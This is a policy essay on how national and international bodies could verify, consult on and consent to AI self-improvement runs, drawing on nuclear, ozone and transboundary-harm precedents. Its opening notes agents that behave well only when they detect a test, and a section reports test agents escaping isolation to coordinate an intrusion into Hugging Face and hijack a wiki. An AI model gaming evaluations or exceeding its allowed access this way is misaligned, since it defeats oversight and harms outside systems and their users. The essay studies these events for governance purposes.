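An international body could repeat a test of a model's abilities if it had the same model, the same tools and enough computing power. It would need proof that the developer hadn't supplied a weaker version. The regulator could provide this by recording a digital fingerprint of the model it tested, which the body could compare with the copy it received. A second test would catch a regulator that invented a score, but it might not catch a weakness that both tests shared. For example, an agent that behaves well only when it notices a test could pass every time, and some agents in the third joint exercise showed signs of recognizing that a scenario was simulated.

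Records of computing power are closer to nuclear accounts. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that large-scale AI development needs a lot of physical equipment, which is easier to monitor than data or algorithms, and that inspectors can measure the equipment's use. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. Existing hardware would be enough to verify some of them, but others would require major investment.

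The records would have to be quite precise. Suppose a training run needs 10^26 operations and each chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second. With 30,000 chips, the run would take about 96 days. A country with 600,000 such chips could hide the run in 5% of their working time over that period. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem at large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kg, ten times the amount the IAEA associates with one bomb. Nuclear inspectors therefore use cameras, seals and frequent visits as well as accounts, and AI inspectors would also need evidence besides the recorded totals of chip use.

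An international body could partly re-test a claim about how much of a developer's research is done by AI by regrading a sample of tasks from the developer's logs. It would have to choose the tasks itself and be sure that the logs were complete. Even then, the graders might disagree about what counts as AI leading a task.

No test can establish what a developer plans to do with a finished model. An international body could read the minutes of the meeting at which managers approved a run, to see what evidence they had and whether anyone objected. But managers who expect an inspection can write the minutes with inspectors in mind, and the outcome of even a long, well-documented discussion may have been settled in advance. A regulator that has dealt with the same managers for years may judge their candor better than a visiting inspector would, but a foreign government has no way to check that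 judgment.

An international body may also not know whose findings to rely on. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* observes that in both the United States and China, the bodies that know most about testing models often lack authority, while those with authority lack the capacity to test. An international body might therefore receive a good evaluation from an office that couldn't stop a run, along with an approval from a ministry that hadn't understood the evaluation.

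### Dividing the work between national and international authorities

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes that national rules could include advance approvals and reports on how data centers use their computing power. An international agency modeled on the IAEA could harmonize and monitor those national systems. National regulators would do most of the daily work, and the agency would check whether they applied the rules properly.

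In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, the law professors Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published a day later on the website Just Security, they argue that states can constrain development and deployment in ways that can be "verified, reported, and independently audited". Their model would fit a system in which national regulators verify and report while international auditors check the results, though the work could be divided in other ways.

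How much auditing such an arrangement needs depends on whether their first argument is right. If restraint is best for each country whatever the other does, neither gains much from falsifying a report, and checking a small sample might be enough. If the two countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma like Conitzer's, each gains by secretly breaking the agreement, so auditors would have to assume that a regulator might help its own developers cheat.

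### When reliance is reasonable

An international body should rely on a national finding only if it can repeat the measurement without the regulator's permission. Checking a random sample may be enough for routine records, such as data center logs. For a large self-improvement run, the body should re-test nearly every finding that the approval depends on. The national work would still save time by showing the body which tests to repeat and where the model came close to a limit.

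The regulator should be separate from the developer, and its report should state who produced each finding. If the developer's staff ran a test and the regulator only read the results, the international body should treat those results as the developer's own. Regulators also need to agree on their methods before they test a model, including how much effort to put into drawing out its abilities. Otherwise a government could choose the method that produced the result it wanted.

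The body must also be able to stop relying on a regulator quickly. In 2019 China could ban the 737 MAX from its airspace without American consent, but no country can switch off a model in another country's data center. A treaty could suspend an approval as soon as the body found a serious discrepancy and keep it suspended until the body had made a fresh assessment. The state that hosts the developer would still have to enforce the suspension.

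The body should avoid basing its decision on intentions or the quality of managers' judgment where it can. It could instead require a developer to demonstrate that people can stop an automated research run, and then test the shutdown procedure itself.

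## Should states without frontier developers have a say?

States without frontier developers have a strong claim to be told about dangerous self-improvement steps and to comment before anyone approves them. Their claim to a vote is weaker, though reasonable for the few steps that could harm everyone, and no single state has a good claim to block one. In practice, international law gives them less than this, because its rules on notice and consultation come from disputes between neighboring states over rivers and factories.

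### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents instead coordinated and broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information. Hugging Face, which French entrepreneurs founded in New York, runs a website where developers around the world share AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

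OpenAI's agents hijacked user accounts on Hugging Face and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), so an earlier warning might have helped the company. Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has since opened an investigation into whether OpenAI broke the state's consumer protection laws. Most foreign governments would find it much harder than Alabama to make OpenAI answer their questions. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European think tank cep, observes that the public knows only what two companies were willing to disclose about the attack.

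Even the European Union may have no right to be told about such accidents. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and posted about 18,000 messages on it. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI later sent an incident report to the European Commission. But the EU AI Act's reporting duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal model it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

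Neither incident seriously harmed a country. They are good evidence that a failure at a developer can affect outsiders who never agreed to the test, but they give little indication of how bad a later failure could be.

### The all-affected principle

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whom a decision affects should have a right to take part in making it. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) traces its appeal to the intuition that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. The best-known defense of the principle is *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) by the political philosopher Robert Goodin, who contrasts it with the more familiar idea that only the people whom a law binds should help to make it. A fishing quota binds a country's own fishermen but can affect foreign fishermen too. Similarly,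 an American law on automated AI research would bind American developers, but a runaway system could harm people in Kenya.

The outcome of a decision can determine whom it affects. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, imagines a project that would change only A's situation if it went ahead and only B's if it didn't. If only people affected by the final decision could vote, nobody would know who the voters were until after the vote. Goodin therefore includes everyone any of the options could affect. For a self-improvement run, that includes people an unsafe system might harm and patients who would wait longer for a treatment if the approver refused.

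Critics object that almost everyone could be affected by almost everything, since any dollar spent in one place could have helped someone elsewhere. Goodin accepts this and writes that the principle would ideally mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Because that is impossible, he suggests that international law could compensate people for the effects of decisions they had no part in. Lagerspetz thinks Goodin's concession to the critics defeats the principle's purpose. People adopted the principle to work out where the boundaries between decision-making groups should lie, and on Goodin's reading there should ideally be no boundaries. Even if all of humanity can't decide, it doesn't follow that the next largest group should.

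This objection is weaker for dangerous self-improvement than for most decisions. If a loss of control could kill people in every country, it isn't absurd to say that every country has a stake. Goodin also suggests a narrower claim in a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024). Distant people might vote only on the kinds of law that systematically affect them, much as federal systems divide powers between levels of government. Giving states without frontier developers a say only over runs above a high capability threshold would fit that model and leave most automated research unaffected.

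Being affected by a decision does not always give someone a right to a say in it. *Self Determination and the All Affected Principle* repeats an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which four men propose to the same woman. Her answer matters greatly to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. A developer might claim a similar right to decide what it does with its own computers. That claim is much less convincing when the work endangers other people, but it does answer some objections. For example, a Kenyan software company that would lose customers to a better model is affected by a training run, but has no right to stop it for that reason.

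Even people at real risk of harm don't usually get a veto. Drivers and airlines impose small risks on strangers every day, and if each stranger could refuse, nobody could travel. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Most pedestrians, for example, benefit from the roads that put them at risk. A country that faces the full risk of AI self-improvement and gets few of the benefits has a stronger complaint than a pedestrian. But sharing the benefits more fairly might resolve that complaint without giving the country control over the research.

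The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal apply these ideas to AI in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*. They argue that people affected by AI should collectively choose the goals of governing it, as well as benefit from good results. Companies have expertise and market power, but nobody has authorized them to decide on other people's behalf. A developer that asked thousands of Kenyans what they think might make a better decision, but it would still lack that authority. Erman and Furendal hold that authority has to come from a democratic procedure, such as an election, or from a body authorized by one.

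This test also raises problems for governments. International bodies usually count states, whereas the all-affected principle is about people. By Erman and Furendal's standard, a government that does not hold competitive elections has little authority to speak for its population. One vote per state would give Iceland's 400,000 people the same weight as India's 1.4 billion. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses giving more voting weight to people who are more affected by a decision. If a disaster would threaten everyone about equally, this would come close to weighting each state by its population.

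### What the law gives exposed states

In the 1950s, France planned to divert water from Lake Lanoux, in the Pyrenees, to generate electricity, and to return the same amount before the river reached Spain. Spain argued that treaties between the two countries required its consent. In 1957 an arbitral tribunal decided that France had to consult Spain in good faith and give its interests reasonable weight, but could then build without its consent. The tribunal was reluctant to give one state a veto over another's use of its own territory without a clear rule. It also noted that Spain had not clearly claimed that the works would create an abnormal risk, a claim that states exposed to AI self-improvement could make.

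The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm set out a fuller procedure. The country where a dangerous activity takes place (the "state of origin") must require prior authorization for it and for any major change to it. Before authorizing the activity, the state must assess the risk to other countries. If it finds a risk of significant harm, it must notify the states likely to suffer it, share the information behind its assessment, and wait up to six months for their replies. The states then consult on how to prevent the harm. If they can't agree, the state of origin may go ahead but must take the others' interests into account.

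In 2010 the International Court of Justice applied similar duties to Uruguay, which had authorized two pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina. The judges held that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment when an industrial project may cause significant harm across a border, especially to a shared resource. They left the content of the assessment largely to each state. They found, by 13 votes to 1, that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and negotiate with Argentina before authorizing the mills. But they found no unlawful pollution, and Uruguay did not have to dismantle the mill already operating.

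Parts of this law fit AI self-improvement well. The Commission's articles cover activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm, and they protect states that don't border the state of origin. The law can probably cover a global risk too, since the International Court of Justice confirmed in a 2025 advisory opinion on climate change that states' duty to prevent significant environmental harm extends to the global climate. If the articles applied to automated AI research, the United States would need an authorization system, which it does not have.

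However, the articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". They would probably cover an AI system shutting down a foreign power grid, but might not cover one copying private files. The articles also let the state of origin withhold industrial secrets and information vital to national security, which could include most of the evidence about a frontier model. The articles are not a treaty, and it is unclear how many of them bind states as customary international law.

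The difficulty of estimating the risk is a bigger problem. In a 2015 judgment involving Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the court held that a state must notify and consult its neighbor if its own assessment confirms a risk of significant harm. A government with no accepted way to measure the danger of a self-improvement run could conclude, in good faith or not, that the risk was too small to report. Under the Commission's articles, another state with reasonable grounds for concern could still demand notice and consultation, and could ask for safeguards or even a temporary suspension during the consultation. But probably only the developer would have the evidence that state needed.

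States exposed to the risks of AI self-improvement could seek an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice without the consent of the United States or China. The UN General Assembly requested the court's opinion on climate change after a campaign led by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu. A majority of the Assembly could also ask what states owe each other when their companies automate AI research. The opinion would not be binding, but it would give smaller states a common legal position.

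### The Large Hadron Collider

In 2008, before the European physics laboratory CERN started its Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, some critics feared that it could create a black hole or an exotic particle that would destroy the Earth. CERN had asked a small group of physicists, most of them its own staff, to assess the risk. They pointed out that cosmic rays had already caused at least 100,000 times as many collisions of equal or higher energy on Earth as the whole experimental program would, without destroying it. They also considered dense stars, where any black hole made by cosmic rays would be more likely to stay and grow than on Earth. A committee of outside scientists that advises CERN's governing council endorsed their conclusion that the collider was safe.

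People outside CERN had no effective way to challenge the Large Hadron Collider in court. As an intergovernmental organization, CERN is immune from the courts of its host countries, France and Switzerland. Two men sued in Hawaii, but the judge ruled that the court lacked jurisdiction because the United States had only a limited role in the project. An appeals court later found the feared harm too speculative to give them a right to sue. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order, and Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint because the applicant had not made a coherent case. CERN's 20 member states could have stopped the project through its council, where other countries had no vote.

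The physicists were almost certainly right, so the collider is a respectable precedent for letting experts assess their own project. But Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in "Probing the Improbable" (2010) that a safety argument may itself be wrong. If A means that the argument is sound, the chance of disaster is P(disaster | A) × P(A) + P(disaster | not A) × P(not A). Suppose the risk is one in a billion if the argument is sound and one in a thousand if it is flawed. If there is a one in a thousand chance that it is flawed, the total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the argument implies. Outsiders therefore have good reason to ask for several independent arguments and for reviewers who did not write them.

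A developer that cited the collider as a precedent would have much weaker evidence of safety. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without disaster, but self-improving AI has no comparable natural record. CERN's physicists published their calculations for anyone to check, whereas Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence. CERN also had no shareholders and was not racing a rival that might cause a catastrophe first.

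The legal position is a little better for people harmed by AI. Private developers don't have CERN's immunity, so a company like Hugging Face can sue after an attack. But someone in Kenya who sued to stop a training run would face the same objection as the plaintiffs in Hawaii, that the harm was speculative. Suing afterward offers little protection if the harm is irreversible.

### What these states ask for and what they can withhold

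The presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan and the prime minister of Singapore signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier models. Besides testing and a possible international institution, the text that Finland's president published asks governments to share reports of serious incidents and to give countries in every region "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". It also says that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. None of these requests would give a foreign state power over a training run.

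The call may understate what exposed states want, because all the signatories had to accept the same wording. Of the 22 original signatories, 13 were European, two were African and none were Latin American. India and Japan did not sign, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Still, the requests suit countries that lack experts and computing power. If Kenya had a vote on a training run but nobody to evaluate the model, it would have to rely on what the developer or a friendly country told it.

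Some states without frontier developers could press for more of a say because AI chips depend on their companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips, and South Korean companies make most of the special memory that AI processors need. The Netherlands and Germany, which both signed the September call, could slow the growth of computing power everywhere.

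This leverage is hard to use on a single run. Cutting off new machines would take a long time to reduce the supply of chips, and the developer could keep using the chips it already had. The suppliers also depend on the United States. ASML's most advanced machines contain a light source made in San Diego, which gives Washington influence over where the company may sell them. Taiwan relies on American support against China. The Netherlands has used its leverage mostly to keep the best machines out of China, as Washington asked.

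A state that hosts a data center can act faster, because it can attach conditions to permits or cut off the power. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. If a developer trained a frontier model there, the Emirates would arguably become a state of origin under the Commission's articles, with its own duty to require authorization for the work. But a host that demanded too much could lose the project to a more lenient country.

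A large market also gives a state bargaining power. When Anthropic was reluctant to discuss its Mythos model with EU bodies, a Commission spokesperson said new enforcement powers would secure access if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. OpenAI had already offered access to one of its models. Kenya and Kazakhstan can't credibly threaten to close their markets, so if access depends on bargaining power, the poorest exposed states will get the least.

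### What delay could cost poorer states

Consultation could benefit poorer countries by adding caution, but it takes time, and the delay could also harm them. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and they ask policymakers to weigh the harm from delayed progress against the risks. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, nearly all of them in Africa. If faster AI research would end those deaths, and a 90-day review postponed that by 90 days, about 150,000 more people would die.

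The case for waiting depends on how large a disaster the review might prevent. To save as many lives on average as the wait would lose, the review would have to reduce the chance of an accident that killed a million people by 15 percentage points, which is a lot to expect. For an accident that killed a billion people, a reduction of 0.015 percentage points would be enough. Governments that mainly fear ordinary cyberattacks could therefore reasonably oppose a wait that governments fearing a loss of control over AI would support.

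The example also assumes that discoveries reach poor countries immediately. Effective combination therapy for HIV arrived in 1996, but at the end of 2003 only about 2% of the people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed treatment were getting it. Price and weak health systems delayed treatment for those patients far longer than a 90-day review would have. So the signatories' request for a share of the benefits matters at least as much to their citizens as the speed of the research. Chan and colleagues suggest helping by steering AI research towards treatments for neglected diseases.

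### Information, consultation, a vote or a veto

| Degree of say | What an exposed state would get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Incident reports, notice of large runs and the evaluators' main conclusions | The state may be unable to act on what it learns |
| Consultation | Time to comment, and a written answer before the decision | The approver can listen politely and go ahead |
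| Vote | A share in a collective decision | Governments may trade their votes |
| Veto | The power to stop a run alone | One government can block everyone |

Sharing information with these states is the easiest to justify, because a warning lets people protect themselves whatever the approver decides. A government that knew of the first attacks on Hugging Face accounts could have told its companies to check their systems. Incident reports would also reveal less than a training plan about how to build a powerful model. The reports should cover models that a company uses only internally, since those caused the attack in July.

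Consultation would add little delay if it took place during a review that was happening anyway. If Congress adopted the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei has proposed, exposed states could comment in the first 30 days. They could share a panel of experts instead of sending nearly 200 separate replies. Chan and colleagues already list broader stakeholder input among the conditions governments might set for continued deployment. The approver could still ignore the comments, as France could have ignored Spain's, but if it had to answer them in writing, other states could at least see when its reasons were weak.

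A vote would force the approver to count outsiders' losses, but governments could also sell their votes. In Conitzer's terms, a state that expects a benefit of 0.2 and a harm of 0.5 should vote against a run. If the developer's government offered it cheap computing power worth 0.4, the state would gain 0.1 by voting yes, although the run would be just as dangerous for everyone else. Critics have long accused Japan of trading aid for votes in the whaling commission, which Japan denies. Governments would have less reason to sell their votes if every country received benefits regardless of how it voted.

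Giving each exposed state a veto would probably block most large runs, including safe ones. If each of the UN's 193 members independently approved 99% of good projects, only about 14% of those projects would be approved by all of them. A government could also refuse a safe run until somebody paid it to agree, and the United States and China would be unlikely to join a system that let any country do this. If blocking a run required many exposed states to act together, the power would be much harder to sell or abuse.

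## What would an international body's consent involve, and could it work?

If an international body had to consent to AI self-improvement, any step above an agreed size would be illegal in every member state until the body approved it. No international body has that power over AI today, and people who have tried to design one disagree about whether it should approve dangerous work under conditions or keep forbidding it.

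### Four designs

The most detailed design is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would be led by an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body would handle daily operations, but either council member could veto its decisions. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, with exemptions for work such as medical AI. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the developer's government would have to disclose the code, the data and the planned computing power, and inspectors from both countries, present in the data center, would have to approve the run in writing.

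The upper limit is a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, so the inspectors would mostly approve models far behind today's best. The draft would ban self-improvement, because it forbids research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. The ban could last decades. The conditions for lifting it might include a record of solving alignment problems over several years and a consensus that the methods work, but the draft leaves the details open.

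Such a body would have to keep updating its limits. By the estimate the draft uses, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. If some research evaded the ban and that trend continued, in three years a training run of 10^24 operations would produce the same ability that takes 2.7 × 10^25 operations now. The head of the technical body could therefore tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both council members agreed to keep it.

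The draft mainly regulates training because, in August 2025, existing models seemed unlikely to do much to advance superintelligence just by running. That assumption was out of date a year later, when Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. Scher and colleagues concede that a model able to automate much of AI development would also need controls on its use, and that these would be more invasive.

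*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would also rule out approval for a long time. National regulators would first ban AI systems from improving other AI systems and license the largest models. An AI Safety Board would set the licensing thresholds, according to a ControlAI brief. International institutions would then stop rivalry between states from undoing these rules. The plan is meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while scientists learn to build powerful AI that people can control. To spare ordinary software, the ban covers only systems produced by mathematical optimization. One reader objected that this still covers nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT.

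The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario that recommends a course of action called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan depends on a joint regulatory regime, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped to write the scenario. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes the plan as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to become confident in their systems without fearing that the other will cut corners. Joint regulation presumably means that either government could hold up a dangerous step. AI still advances in the scenario, where only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

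The leaders' call of September 2026, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, suggests an institution that would convene states at capability thresholds but approve nothing. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board agrees on standards for banks by consensus and cannot force any country to apply them.

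| Design | Who decides, and by what vote | What would justify a yes | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | The United States and China, by consensus | For a smaller run, approved techniques only; for lifting the ban, a long record of solving alignment problems | No deadline for approving a run; five days to answer another state's concern |
| *A Narrow Path* | Nobody may approve AI that improves AI; national regulators license large models | A mature science of controllable AI | About 20 years |
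| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | The United States and China, presumably both | Confidence that the systems are safe | About a decade |
| Leaders' call (President of the Republic of Finland) | Nobody; states meet | Does not arise | After a model crosses a threshold |

### What shared consent could achieve

A national regulator cannot bind a rival developer in another country, so the fear of falling behind that rival remains a reason to approve a risky self-improvement run. An international body that included both countries could remove that reason, because its decision would apply to both and neither would fall behind the other by refusing.

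Joint consent also needs less trust than an exchange of national approvals. If a Chinese inspector had read the training plan and signed it, the Chinese government would not have to take the US government's word that the run was safe.

An international agreement would have to cover many countries. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, it might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. They expect the United States and China to bring in nearly all other countries by offering access to AI infrastructure or, failing that, through sanctions. If they are right, only an agreement on that scale could make a refusal last long enough for safety research to benefit.

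### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, governments tried to create an international body to approve work on a dangerous technology. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an authority that would own or manage all atomic activities dangerous to world security and license the rest. American advisers had concluded that inspectors could not reliably police national plants, so the authority would do the most dangerous work itself.

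The Soviet Union did not want foreign inspectors moving freely around a country it kept largely closed. It also objected to a plan that let the United States keep its bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban first, with all stocks destroyed within three months. Baruch also insisted that no state should be able to veto the punishment of a violation, but Moscow expected the American side to win most votes at the UN and would not give up its veto. On December 31, 1946, the commission backed Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The United States had tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949.

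An AI treaty would face the same disputes. A freeze would preserve the American lead, so China might demand advanced chips in return for accepting one. American officials could object that supplying the chips would give up that lead. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the lead among their plan's drawbacks. But the United States has less to give up than it did in 1946, because its lead is about six months, compared with the four years between the first American and Soviet bombs. A small gap also makes cheating more dangerous, because a few months of secret work could put the trailing country ahead.

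### Exemptions for a banned pesticide

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a working system for approving exceptions to a ban. Farmers used one of these chemicals, methyl bromide, to kill pests in soil before planting. Developed countries had to phase it out by 2005 except for "critical uses". A government nominates a use, an expert committee reviews it, and the member states decide together. Under criteria they adopted in 1997, the applicant must show that it has no feasible alternative, that going without would significantly disrupt a market, and that it is trying to cut its use and find substitutes.

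The member states sometimes approved less than a country requested. For 2005 the United States asked for about 10,750 tonnes and got about 9,550, a cut of 11%. For 2008 it asked for about 6,415 tonnes and got about 5,356, a sixth less. By 2016 its request had fallen to about 235 tonnes, which the others approved in full. For 1994, under a similar exemption for essential uses, the member states allowed no new production of halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers, because they judged that substitutes and existing stocks would be enough.

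So an international body can refuse part of a powerful member's request without losing that member. Specific criteria helped, as did requiring the applicant to justify its request. Outside experts could also judge the main question, whether another treatment would kill the same pests, without learning secrets that matter to national security.

The process was slow, though. The United States submitted its first request in early 2003 for use in 2005. The parties failed to agree on it in Nairobi that November and needed a special meeting the following March. In 2006 a federal appeals court also held that the parties' decisions were not law enforceable in American courts. An AI body's refusal would have the same weakness unless Congress wrote the body's decisions into American law.

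Methyl bromide was also easier to bargain over than a training run. Slightly more of it does slightly more damage, so governments could agree on an amount between their positions. An international body could cut a training run by a sixth, but nobody knows whether that would remove the danger, reduce it by a sixth or leave it unchanged.

### Speed, vetoes and secrets

As critics fairly point out, diplomats who meet once a year cannot supervise research that changes every week. How much this matters depends on what needs consent. Suppose five developers each start four very large runs a year, and a team needs 30 days to review each run. That is 600 days of work, which two teams could manage. If each developer also needed consent every week to widen what its agents may do, there would be 260 more decisions a year. At 30 days each, these would require more than 20 additional teams. An international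 body could therefore handle large runs, but it would have to leave the weekly decisions to on-site inspectors or national regulators, under limits it had set in advance.

A great power's veto can be harmless if it applies to starting a run, because deadlock keeps the run from starting, but fatal if it applies to orders to stop, because deadlock lets the run continue. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains both kinds. The American and Chinese inspectors must each agree before a monitored run begins, but each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States could apparently cancel an order pausing an American run. The council must also approve surprise inspections by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters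 of the governing council votes against it within 12 hours. That rule would suit AI much better, though no state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

A body without China would be close to useless because it could not stop a Chinese run. Some people will object to giving authoritarian governments any say over American research, but the treaty can limit what members gain from taking part. The draft gives states no access to models that others have trained. International inspectors have long visited some of China's civilian nuclear plants, although its nuclear regulators are not independent of the Communist Party either. The greater danger is probably to people inside member states. A treaty that tracks chips and interviews researchers would give a repressive government new reasons to watch its own scientists. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could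 misuse these powers, but argue that a private race to superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten individuals in control, which would be worse.

The draft protects developers' secrets cleverly. Inspectors would read a developer's training code but could not take devices or data out of the building. Approved runs could use only techniques from an agreed list, so the code would contain little worth stealing. The list would no longer protect secrets if the body began approving self-improvement at the frontier, because inspectors would then have to examine new methods. The ban on removing devices and data also can't stop inspectors from remembering what they read.

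A body with a monopoly on approval could abuse it, and its members might refuse a newcomer's run to protect their own companies. As a last resort, states may even use cyberattacks or military force under the draft against anyone who seems to be building superintelligence. The Executive Council reviews such attacks afterwards, but since it decides by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. That is a serious flaw in a system meant to reassure everybody else. An independent court, published reasons and a rule against voting on one's own case would help.

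The risk grows if the body also runs a laboratory, as Baruch's authority would have. *A Narrow Path* includes an international research project called GUARD, and one reader of the plan likened it to a Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors. Whoever approved GUARD's work would need to be separate from GUARD, for the same reason that Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission.

### A spreadsheet full of conditions

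Even an honest, well-designed body would need to know when to consent. The FAR.AI working group on conditions for RSI struggled with that question in October 2026. Conitzer recalls that the group's leader wanted concrete, achievable conditions, but one person assigned to the group refused to join because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others were skeptical too, but over two sessions they filled a spreadsheet with conditions, on the understanding that several would probably have to hold at once.

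Conitzer sorts the outcomes members had in mind into three levels. The new AI might be a much stronger version of today's, still mostly confined to computers. It might control factories and robots but reason in ways people can follow. Or it might think in terms humans can't grasp, so its asking us for guidance would be like our asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. Stronger cybersecurity might be enough for the first outcome but almost irrelevant to the third. He reports no vote on the list, and the first condition he would set is a clearer way of thinking about the question.

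These people broadly shared a concern about safety and had no national interests to defend, so diplomats would start further apart. If the body adopted every condition that any member thought necessary, it would refuse almost every project. With 12 independent conditions, each 80% likely to be met, a project would satisfy all of them only 7% of the time. If the body adopted only the three conditions that everyone accepted, a project would pass 51% of the time, perhaps without anyone examining the danger some members feared most. The choice of list would matter more than the votes on particular runs.

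If runs needed the body's consent and its members never agreed on criteria, every run would be blocked, which supporters of a ban would welcome. If the body could only object, the same disagreement would let every run through. Members would probably trade approvals for chips, market access or concessions on other subjects. The Montreal experts had a question they could answer before governments began to bargain, but AI evaluators do not yet have one for RSI. They might start with a narrower test, such as whether people can reliably halt an automated research run, though passing it would not prove that the resulting model was safe.

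### Where governments and companies stand

The United States opposes such a body. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticized the UN and similar organizations for "burdensome regulations" and called for countering Chinese influence in them, according to Opinio Juris' *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025). That September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI.

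A year later, after the attack on Hugging Face, the position had hardly changed. In his speech to the General Assembly, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026). The next day, September 23, Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new global structure (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). The only real change has been a move towards direct talks with China, through the dialogue and incident channel that the two leaders set up later that week.

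China has been friendlier to international institutions, but it has not offered to let one approve its research. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to host in Shanghai. The proposal focused on cooperation, shared rules and help for countries with less access to AI. At the Security Council in September 2026, Ambassador Fu Cong defended every country's freedom to choose its own AI technology and urged countries to promote open-source models. Once a developer has released a model's weights, no approver can control who uses it to do research, so wide release of the strongest models would weaken a consent system.

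Other governments want more. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband promised to put control of AI at the center of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told Zeff and colleagues that all he heard from the American president was the need to beat China. These governments could build an institution without the United States, but it would have no authority over the developers that matter most.

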